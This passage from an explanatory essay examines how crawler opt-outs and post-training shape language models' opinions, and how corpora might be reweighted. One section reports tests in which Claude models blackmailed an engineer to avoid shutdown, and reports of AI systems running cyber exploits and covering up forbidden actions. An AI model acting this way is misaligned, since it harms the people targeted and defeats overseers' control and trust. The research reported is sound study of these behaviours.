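Tice and colleagues found that their effect largely survived post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them before post-training. The amount of text may also contribute, since Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens. Their experiment is closer in both order and amount to how models are trained on people's web writing, which also comes before post-training.

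### Training without the sites that refuse

Researchers on two projects have removed the text of websites that disallow AI crawlers and trained models on the rest. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the resulting difference in performance the data compliance gap. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages from Common Crawl, and removed all pages, old and new, from every site whose robots.txt file disallowed at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the tokens.

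Refusal hardly changed the balance of this corpus. News articles and pages on science and technology lost a little of their share, and personal blogs gained a little.

Fan and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained without the refusing sites averaged 42.8. The second model leads only because of one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5 and the first scored 52.2. Without Winogrande, the first model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Both differences in the averages are small enough to treat as noise.

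The researchers also trained a third model without any pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they refused. It averaged 42.6 percent and did no worse on questions about recent changes or political facts, partly because other websites had republished news articles. In the full corpus, 0.354 percent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267 percent still did after the refusing sites were removed.

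Some specialised knowledge did suffer. The model trained without refusing sites was worse at questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting facts altered to mislead it. To test biomedical knowledge, the researchers used a different design. They took a model trained without the refusing sites and added some of them back near the end of training. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding medical sites raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the first score fell by 0.4 points and the second rose by 0.6. The evidence for a biomedical loss therefore comes mainly from one long run.

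In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe applying the same policy on a much larger scale for Apertus, a family of models from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. They checked the robots.txt files of the million domains that supplied the most English text and the million that supplied the most text in other languages. They then removed all text from the sites that had opted out, including pages archived as early as 2013.

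| Corpus | Tokens before | Tokens after | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8% |
| FineWeb-2 (other languages) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 4% |

English lost a larger share of its text, although the other languages together lost more tokens. Their losses fell mainly on European languages with plenty of web text, so refusal probably did little further harm to languages such as Amharic. The developers set the balance between languages themselves, at about 40 percent non-English text, so refusal didn't determine that either.

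Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept a site's text if its robots.txt file was unavailable. Old posts from a forum that has shut down can therefore stay in the corpus, because the forum no longer has a robots.txt file that could exclude them.

Fan and colleagues measured knowledge, and the token counts for Apertus measure volume. Neither shows whether refusal changes a model's opinions, and no published study appears to have tested this. Giving Apertus an opinion survey would not settle the question, because its developers did not train an otherwise identical model on text that included the refusing sites. They also removed the 5 percent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, and a survey could not separate any effect of that filter from the effect of refusal.

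FineWeb-Edu is also a poor corpus for this purpose. A classifier selected its pages for educational content, so much of the debate from news sites and forums was probably missing before anyone applied the refusals.

### From added documents to missing writers

Tice and colleagues cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent with 1 percent synthetic text, but this does not show that losing 8 percent of a corpus would change a model's opinions. The synthetic text was far more concentrated than any group's writing. Each test question had about 2,800 matching documents on either side, or roughly two million tokens, and every document described a similar decision, with reasons for the choice. The childminder and people who share her views might mention childcare in a few sentences among posts about car seats and school places, and they would not all agree.

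The synthetic documents also described an AI assistant, the same character that the test asked about. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested how much this matters by training models on two sets of 5,400 documents. One set promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI, and the other stated that AI assistants naturally care about animals. The second set had the larger effect. Parents who write about childcare rarely say what an AI system should think of it, so their posts may influence an assistant less.

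Repetition also matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, added the answers to some test questions to a model's pretraining text. Four repetitions raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19. Scattered remarks on a subject may have as little effect as the four repetitions did.

Tice and colleagues' filtering is a closer comparison with refusal by websites. They removed 9.3 percent of the text, about the share that refusing sites supply, which lowered misaligned choices by 14 points. But their filter removed most of the text on the subject being tested, whereas refusal removes some of the text on every subject.

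A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $r$ be the share of a corpus's text on some issue that comes from refusing sites, $a_r$ the level of agreement in that text, and $a_k$ the level in the text that remains. Before the removal, agreement in the corpus is $r\,a_r+(1-r)\,a_k$, and afterwards it is $a_k$. The change is

$$\Delta = r\,(a_k-a_r)$$

Suppose refusing sites are 20 points more favourable to free childcare than other sites. If they supply 8 percent of the text on childcare, removing them lowers support in the corpus by 1.6 points. If the debate takes place mainly on large news sites and refusing sites supply 45 percent of the text, support falls by 9 points. Refusal therefore probably has little effect on most issues and a noticeable effect on a few.

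Small, scattered removals can still have measurable effects. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing the toxic or hateful sentences from a very small corpus, 3.39 percent of the total, significantly reduced the model's social bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt general performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the smaller size of the corpus cannot explain the result. However, hateful sentences have a more uniform message than a group's everyday writing, so this result too may overstate the effect of refusal.

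### How to test the effect of refusal on opinions

Researchers could measure the effect directly with existing methods. They would need an English corpus that records web addresses and still contains plenty of news and forum posts, and the robots.txt files of its sites from a fixed date. With these, they could make six versions of the corpus.

| Version | What the researchers remove | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
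| Full | Nothing | Baseline |
| Refusal | All text from refusing sites | Measures the effect of refusal |
| Random loss | The same number of tokens, chosen at random | Shows the effect of a smaller corpus |
| Matched loss | The same number of tokens on the same topics and in the same formats, from sites that admit crawlers | Separates who wrote the text from what it was about |
| Refusal with copies | Text from refusing sites and copies of it elsewhere | Shows how much republishing hides |
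| One-sided loss | Half the documents on one side of a few chosen issues | Shows whether the test can detect a known change |

The matched version matters most for interpretation. If it shifts opinions as much as the refusal version does, the loss of certain subjects is the cause, and developers could correct it by rebalancing topics. If only the refusal version shifts them, the writers on refusing sites must differ from other people who write about the same subjects. The one-sided version guards against a false negative. On an issue where 70 percent of documents are favourable, removing half of those lowers the favourable share to 54 percent. If a test cannot detect a change of this size, it could not detect the effect of refusal either.

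Every model would train on the same number of tokens with the same settings. Before training, the researchers would estimate $\Delta$ for perhaps twenty issues by classifying documents as for or against each one, as Ceron and colleagues did for eight. They could then plot the change in each model's opinions against the predicted change. A slope near 1 would mean the model's opinions follow the corpus, and a slope near 0 would mean they do not. Most predicted changes will probably be small, because the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined had similar political leanings.

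**Measuring opinions.** Small models are bad at multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues' models scored 32 percent on MMLU, a four-option test on which guessing yields 25. It would be better to compare the probabilities a model gives to opposite endings of a sentence, such as "Free childcare would help" and "Free childcare would harm". *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small training runs predict larger ones, supports this approach. It found that at small scales, measures based on answer likelihoods predict which corpus is better at least as well as accuracy does.

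The researchers should also let the models continue text freely and sort the continuations by the opinion they express. Some prompts would give no clue about the writer, some would give a faint clue, and some would name the writer's group. The prompts with faint clues matter most because faint clues produced the largest change in the two-group example.

Each model should answer the test questions twice, once as a base model and once after identical post-training, because a base model may answer too inconsistently to show an effect of the changed text. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers to an American election survey, while their instruction-tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. For the second round, researchers could use the measure in *How Does Post-Training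 Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which checks whether a model's answers are closer to the majority answers of one group, such as Democrats, or another. This measure ignores disagreement within each group, so it should supplement the other tests.

**The number of runs.** Two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the number of runs per version needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of $\Delta$ at the usual 5 percent level is roughly

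$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation is one point, detecting a change of 1.6 points would require about six runs by this formula, or seven or eight after a small-sample correction. Three runs would be more than enough to detect a change of 9 points. The true standard deviation is unknown, so the researchers should first estimate it from repeated runs on the full corpus.

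Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours to train on Nvidia H100 processors. Processor time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model of the size Fan and colleagues used, trained on 100 billion tokens, should take about 800 hours. Six versions with eight runs each would take about 38,000 hours, about as much as two of Tice and colleagues' models.

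Bordt and Pawelczyk reduce the number of training runs needed by combining experiments. They ran ten experiments in a single training run by changing 1.8 percent of the text, and replicated five earlier findings. Researchers could similarly remove one side of the debate on several issues in one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their experiments barely interfered with each other, but these covered topics as different as watermarks and arithmetic. Opinions on welfare and taxes tend to go together, so removing text on one issue might change the model's answers on the other. Their method includes a test for such interactions, which researchers can run beforehand on a partly trained model.

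A first test would not require any pretraining. *DataDecide* released models trained on 25 corpora, including Dolma 1.7 with and without its Reddit text, in 14 configurations with three random seeds each. Researchers could ask both sets of Dolma models the same survey questions to see whether removing Reddit changed their answers. These models lack a matched control, so the survey could not separate the effect of Reddit users' opinions from the effect of the subjects they write about. But it would estimate how much answers vary between runs and give an early indication of whether removing one large community's text has a detectable effect.

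## How much of the skew survives post-training

Most people who use a language model use an assistant, and the company that built it decided after pretraining how it should answer. If those decisions determine the model's values, it hardly matters whether the childminder's post reached the corpus.

Some earlier results fit this objection. The opinions expressed by OpenAI's base model davinci were closest to those of people on low incomes, while those of text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback, were closer to those of liberals and high earners. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's work on animal welfare, training on 5,000 unrelated examples erased almost all of the advantage one training set had over another. But Tice and colleagues' models still behaved very differently from one another after identical post-training.

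### Supervised finetuning sets stances quickly

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions that four Llama and Qwen base models expressed throughout post-training. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

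Supervised finetuning, the first stage of post-training, changed the answers early in the training run. Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first 9 percent of training. Training the same base model instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised neutrality by only 1 point and support for immigration by 15.

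Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and didn't plan which opinions the examples would express.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation, the next stage, rarely changes these stances. In the two common datasets they used, the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and seldom in opinion. But on climate change, two of the three algorithms they tried raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca had on immigration.

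In each of 9,453 pairs of answers, one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was labelled as better. Proximal policy optimisation, an older reinforcement learning method, changed support by no more than 2 points in either direction.

A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view of supervised finetuning in 2026. The researchers finetuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, skipped the later training stages, and compared these models with the released ones. Both sets of models scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming. The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models.

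Neither study measures how much pretraining contributed. Bhatia and colleagues leave that question to later work, and the Google team credits pretraining and finetuning together. It may also be wrong to say that WildChat overrode the web, because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in it. The finetuned models therefore learned to imitate another model, which had its own web corpus and post-training.

### What later training builds on

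Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of such training:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. $Z_x$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If two answers earn the same reward, the odds between them don't change.

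In the two-group example, agreement with free childcare was 41.4 percent in the corpus before group B's platform closed and 34.7 percent afterwards. Suppose one base model reproduces the first figure and another reproduces the second, and both then go through the same reinforcement learning.

| Effect of the reward on the odds of agreeing | Model trained before the closure | Model trained after it | Difference |
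|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 34.7% | 6.7 points |
| Multiplied by 3 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 6.5 points |
| Multiplied by 50 | 97.3% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |

A very strong reward nearly removes the effect of the lost text, but also produces an assistant that almost never disagrees. A moderate reward moves both models by about 27 points and leaves the difference between them nearly unchanged. A company can therefore change an assistant's opinions a great deal without correcting the effect of text missing from its corpus.

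Real training only approximates the formula. Supervised finetuning doesn't follow it at all, because it trains the model to predict the demonstrations and can completely replace the model's earlier odds.

### Reward models that differ by family

The calculation also assumes that pretraining does not affect the reward. In practice, developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Christian and colleagues tested whether the original model's preferences persist in the reward model's scores.

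One study examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. It gave each model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the model's score for every token in its vocabulary. It then compared the ranks of words on a list compiled by psychologists. Some of these words concern agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "capability"), and others concern communion, the forming of relationships ("love", "friends").

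Over 27 prompts of this kind, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on 27 prompts about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect a preference. When one developer built a reward model on each family with the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

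The Llama-based and Gemma-based models both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was wider for the Gemma-based models. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues looked at earlier versions of the models to find where the difference began. They found the same split in the probabilities of the assistants Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and in their base models before post-training.

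They also inverted the formula above. If training on some reward would convert one model into another, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities equals that reward, up to a constant. They weighted the ratios so that words neither model would produce didn't count. For the prompt about the greatest thing, "Freedom" was the word that best separated Llama from Gemma, and "Love" ranked next to last of about 85,500 tokens, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants of different sizes, and the difference generally grew with model size.

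Preference data can shrink the difference. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Roughly 100,000 preference pairs offset most of it, but even that amount did not close the gap between either family and Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion more than Gemma did. Two reward models from another team were still far apart after more than 630,000 preference pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write and may preserve its preferences too.

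This is good evidence that something from pretraining survives preference training, but much weaker evidence that what survives is the balance of voices on the web. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differ in their architecture, tokenisers, filters and training methods as well as in their text, and neither company has published its corpus. Christian and colleagues also started their reward models from assistants, so the initial gap included whatever the companies had added in post-training. And a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever is very different from a view on who should pay for childcare.

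### Lopsided examples make a more lopsided model

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* is a more controlled study that varied the opinions directly, but in post-training data. It used OpinionQA questions on which majorities of two groups of Americans gave opposing answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

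For each pair, they built eleven training sets, in which the share of examples using the first group's answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They trained three base models on these sets in five ways, all starting with supervised finetuning. One stopped there, and the others continued with direct preference optimisation, with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers, or with both in either order. They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and held back the other half for testing.

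They then counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and calculated

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model's answers favor the two groups equally often. If 70 percent of the examples come from the first group and the score is 0.85, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points.

The eight training sets that were uneven but not entirely one-sided were on average 25 points from an even split, out of a possible 50. The table gives the corresponding distance for the trained models, averaged over the three models and five methods.

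| Groups compared | Questions covered in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 36.7 | 21.7 |
| More and less educated | 35.4 | 9.8 |
| Evangelicals and others | 37.7 | 20.5 |

On the questions that training covered, the majority opinion thus rose from 75 percent of the examples to about 87 percent of the answers, while the minority opinion fell from 25 percent to about 13 percent. Part of this could come from counting only the most probable answer, because a model that gives an option a 70 percent chance then counts as choosing it every time. The researchers still found amplification when they compared full probabilities. The amplification mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

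The experiment cannot show how much of the web's influence the new examples displaced. Before training on those examples, the base models picked the first option listed for at least 94.9 percent of the questions, whatever it was, so their answers gave no measure of their initial opinions. The experiment also doesn't establish that pretraining amplifies imbalances in the same way, since web pages rarely consist of survey questions with one answer attached.

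### Preferences that later stages keep

The study's second experiment is more relevant to how much of the skew survives. The researchers further trained each of eleven versions of a Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent, on new data mixtures.

A second round of supervised finetuning with a mixture between 40 and 60 percent brought the model back to an even score, whatever its starting point. With direct preference optimisation, balanced data left the models close to where they had been, and an extreme preference shifted only when a clear majority of the examples opposed it. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored an even score.

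Balancing the opinions in the preference data does not by itself balance the model. If a leaning from web text survives supervised finetuning, the later stages will probably preserve it, because rewarding opinions equally does not change their relative odds.

A model can also keep traces of an earlier preference after its survey answers have changed. Among models that ended on the Democratic side after two stages, the researchers compared those that had been neutral after the first with those that had been Democratic throughout. When told to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, the first group changed 39 percent of the relevant answers and the second changed 14 percent.

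Further training on Republican answers had a similar effect. It switched 37 percent of answers to the Republican side in models that had started there before later stages reversed them, compared with 26 percent in models that had been Democratic all along. After three-stage training, the figures were 83 and 28 percent. Two assistants can therefore give the same survey answers but differ in how easily further training changes those answers. The first stage in these tests was finetuning, so whether pretraining leaves a comparable trace is still a guess.

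### Opinions inherited from other models

A skewed corpus can also affect a model indirectly, because companies often train new models on answers from existing ones. In the same study, pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences each answered 5,000 questions about pronouns, general knowledge or school arithmetic, none of which called for an opinion. The researchers then trained smaller models on these answers. In every combination they tried, the Democratic-leaning teacher's student agreed more with Democrats than the Republican-leaning teacher's student did, and the same held for education and religion.

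Developers may find it hard to filter such traits out. The Google DeepMind team reports that removing finetuning examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied traits such as negative emotion and a readiness to blackmail in contrived tests. It has several competing explanations for why the filtering failed.

Olmo 3's demonstrations come largely from other companies' models and lean left more heavily than its web text does. A leaning that looks like the developer's decision may therefore come partly from another company's model and the corpus it was trained on, which outsiders cannot inspect.

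### Where post-training does not reach

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude 4 models, placed in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged this behaviour, some other part of post-training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might never have covered this kind of situation. In the third case, the model would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about AI systems under threat usually end badly.

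They favour the third explanation. At the time, nearly all safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave the model emails to read and tools to use. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the training may have been tied to the Claude character rather than to the situation. Reinforcement learning on safety tasks improved behaviour, which counts against the first two explanations.

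The effects of post-training can be narrow. To reduce misaligned behaviour, researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, but training on test-like cases did little to improve the model's behaviour in separate audits.

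Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma produced equally good results on the tests and better results on a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

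Kutasov and colleagues did not alter the original web text, so the claim that Claude fell back on it remains a hypothesis. Stories about good AIs could help even if stories about bad ones had done no harm. Tice and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, because their model made fewer misaligned choices when they removed documents about AI before training. The success of the added documents also supports the objection that a company that writes enough of the right text can change a model's dispositions after it has been trained on web text.

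Post-training does not yet reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every situation. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might still act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems has included cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

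For opinions, then, the web's influence should be easiest to find on subjects that post-training leaves out. But the held-back survey questions suggest that post-training can also affect some of those subjects. Training on some partisan questions carried over well to others, while training on questions that divide people by education carried over much less. This is probably because people who share a party's view on taxes often share its view on guns, so a model trained on one view can predict the other. Opinions on free childcare probably also follow party lines, so a model's answers about it may come from demonstrations that never mention children.

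No party's programme covers whether a childminder should need a licence to look after a neighbour's toddler, and few post-training demonstrations will touch on it. On a question like this, an assistant's answer will depend mostly on the threads and articles in its pretraining corpus, which will contain fewer relevant threads if parents' forums blocked crawlers.

Language may matter in the same way. The 2026 assistants that described China's leaders more warmly in Chinese than in English had all been through post-training, though Chinese examples in that training could account for some of the difference. The effect of a changed name on Claude points to another case, writing in somebody else's voice. If a user asks for a scene in which two mothers argue about nursery fees, most of what the model has learned about how such people talk comes from whoever wrote about them on the web.

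## Reweighting the training text

Since post-training leaves part of a corpus's skew in place, developers might try to correct the corpus itself. Survey statisticians correct skewed samples by reweighting them to match known shares of the target population. The same simple arithmetic can be applied to web text, but the information it requires is much harder to obtain than for a poll.

### Three ways to calculate weights

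Post-stratification is the most direct method. The statistician sorts the sample into groups and gives every member of group $g$ the weight

$$w_g=\frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the population and $S_g$ its share of the sample. After group B's platform closes in the two-group example, group A supplies 88.2 percent of the text and B supplies 11.8 percent, although they make up 60 and 40 percent of the population. The weights are therefore 0.60/0.882 = 0.68 for A and 0.40/0.118 = 3.4 for B. They raise agreement with free childcare from 34.7 percent in the raw corpus to the true 46 percent.

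Post-stratification on several traits at once requires the population share of every combination, such as members of B aged 50 or over. Often only the separate totals are available. Raking handles this by adjusting the weights for one trait at a time:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{T_k}{\sum_{j\in k} w_j}\qquad\text{for every text } i \text{ in category } k$$

$T_k$ is the total weight that category $k$ should have. Correcting for age slightly upsets the earlier correction for group, so the statistician repeats both corrections until the totals for age and group match their targets. Suppose a sample of 100 texts comes from a population in which 60 percent of people belong to group A, 40 percent belong to group B, and half are under 50.

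| Writers | Texts in the sample | Total weight after raking | Weight per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 50 | 60 | 25 | 0.42 |
| A, 50 or over | 28 | 35 | 1.25 |
| B, under 50 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| B, 50 or over | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |

Both sets of totals are now right, but the link between age and group still comes from the sample. If the sample misrepresents that link, the weighted figures will too.

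Inverse-propensity weighting starts from each person's chance of being included instead of from population totals. A person with response propensity $p_i$ gets the weight $1/p_i$, and the estimated level of agreement is

$$\hat{Y}=\frac{\sum_{i} Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i} 1/p_i}$$

with both sums running over the people in the sample. A person whose chance of inclusion is one in ten stands for ten people. In the example, A's propensity of 0.5 gives a weight of 2 and B's propensity of 0.1 gives a weight of 10. The ratio is five to one, the same as between 0.68 and 3.4, so the estimate is again 46 percent. The formula also shows why no weight can help people in the coverage gap. Their propensity is zero, and there is no text to multiply.

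### The cost in precision

Weighting makes a sample less precise because a few texts then carry much of the result. The effective sample size for weighted data is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With weights of 0.68 and 3.4, the effective sample size is 57 percent of the actual number of texts. In the raking example, also correcting for age lowers it to 44 percent, mainly because two texts by older members of B count 7.5 times each. If one of those two writers holds unusual views, the reweighted corpus will greatly exaggerate how common those views are.

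Pollsters limit this problem by capping extreme weights. The Pew Research Center typically trims them at about the 1st and 99th percentiles, which makes estimates steadier but gives up a little of the correction. Simmons and Hare describe another remedy for sparse groups, multilevel regression with post-stratification. It estimates opinion in a small group partly from similar groups, then weights the estimates by population. This works for pollsters because they need only a percentage, but a developer needs text to train on, and a better estimate of what older members of B think doesn't provide more text.

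### When the remaining writers are unusual

Group weights cannot fully correct for text that is missing not at random. If only 50 percent of the members of B who remain in the corpus favour free childcare, compared with 70 percent of the whole group, agreement in the raw corpus is 32.4 percent. The same weights as before raise this to 38 percent, which removes only about two fifths of the error.

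A developer who knew the propensities perfectly could give members of B who agree a weight of 14, members of B who disagree a weight of 6, and members of A a weight of 2, which would restore the 46 percent exactly. But the developer could calculate those weights only by already knowing how many of the missing people agree.

Polling for the 2020 US presidential election shows that this can happen even with far better information than any corpus contains. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta et al., 2022) reviewed more than 2,800 public polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. It found that national polls from the last two weeks before the election overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by 3.9 percentage points on average, and state polls by 4.3. The average error in the national polls, counting misses in either direction, was the largest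 in four decades.

Many pollsters had not weighted by education in 2016, and an earlier task force suspected that this had contributed to that year's errors. In 2020, 92 percent of the 317 late state polls that described their adjustments accounted for education. Polls still overstated Democratic support whether they recruited people by random telephone number, from voter lists or online.

Clinton and colleagues then reweighted respondent-level data from several polls to reproduce the actual result. The demographic shares hardly changed, so a wrong mix of ages or races could not have been the main cause of the polling error. Matching the result did require more Republicans and more people who had voted for Trump in 2016. It also required a larger Trump margin in 2016 than had occurred, so weighting to realistic figures for party and past vote would not have fully corrected the polls.

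One explanation is that the Republicans who answered were less favourable to Trump than those who refused, just as the remaining members of B are less favourable to free childcare. Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake, so some may have refused to answer for political reasons. The task force could not test this, because nobody knows how the people who refused had voted. It also could not rule out mistakes about new voters as an explanation.

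Pollsters relied more on political variables when weighting their samples in 2024. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) concludes that this probably made the polls more consistent with each other, but post-election studies suggest that the polls overestimated Hispanic support for Kamala Harris relative to Trump. Agreement among weighted samples is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Pollsters can measure their error against the election result, but a developer who weights a corpus can check how well it represents opinions about childcare only against surveys, which also suffer from nonresponse.

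### Putting weights into pretraining

Developers can apply weights in two ways. They can change the sampling rates, so that the training program draws B's text 3.4 times as often as it otherwise would and A's text 0.68 times as often. Or they can leave the sampling alone and multiply the penalty for each prediction error by the writer's weight:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i w_i\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,1},\ldots,x_{i,t-1})$$

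For a given state of the model, both methods update the parameters in the same direction on average. The updates differ in noise because changing the sampling rates also changes how many of B's texts contribute to each one.

Weighting the loss has sometimes failed in other kinds of network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weighting strongly affected the networks early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data it had no clear relation to the share of new images they labelled as dogs. Removing some of the images of one animal did have a lasting effect, as did weighting combined with certain methods that keep a network's parameters small.

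This happens because a large enough network can classify every training image correctly. A weight matters only when reducing one error increases another, and such a network has no errors left to trade off. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a mathematical account of the effect.

Pretraining differs from the photograph experiment because the same text can have conflicting continuations. If some writers continue "Free childcare would" with praise and others with criticism, no model can give both continuations a probability of 1, so the trade-off remains. Most pretraining text also passes through the model only a few times, whereas the effect of the weights in that experiment faded over hundreds of passes.

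In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on errors in the mathematics text, without adding more of it, raised the score on school mathematics problems from 27.7 to 38.6 percent. The general knowledge score also rose slightly, from 31.4 to 32.3 percent. Most of these results come from single runs, and none concerns opinions, but they show that loss weights can change a language model after realistic pretraining. The effect may still fade if a model trains on the same text so often that it memorises it. This is most likely with scarce text, which needs the largest weights.

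### Balancing languages

Developers already reweight text, though usually to improve a model's abilities. The oldest of these tools balances languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the formula for temperature sampling, in which language $l$, with $\omega_l$ words of text, receives the share

$$\pi_l=\frac{\omega_l^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{l'}\omega_{l'}^{1/\tau}}$$

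At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, each language keeps its natural share. Higher temperatures make the shares more equal. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.3, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3.3. If a corpus has only two languages and one supplies 1 percent of the text, this exponent raises that language's share to 20 percent.

Reweighting that helps small languages can hurt large ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) compares temperatures of 1.43 and 3.33 for Gamayun, a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters. The higher temperature improved the model's predictions in the smallest language tested and in both medium-sized ones, but worsened them in all four large ones. The developers decided not to give small languages extra weight because they were "more concerned with the high-resource languages".

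High temperatures also cause text in small languages to be repeated many times. *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) found that a translation model overfitted its English–Romanian examples before it had finished learning from a larger language pair. The paper's solution is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *UniMax* (2023) instead caps how often each language's text is repeated and otherwise divides the training text as evenly as possible.

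None of these methods accounts for how many people speak a language, so two languages with equal amounts of text receive equal shares even if one has ten times as many speakers. To give each speaker equal weight, a developer would replace $\omega_l^{1/\tau}$ with the number of speakers, which would give Gujarati about 0.8 percent of the corpus instead of 0.0127 percent. This is the easiest kind of demographic weighting, because a program can identify the language of a page without knowing anything else about its author. It would not correct for which of a language's speakers write its web text.

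### Choosing documents and sources

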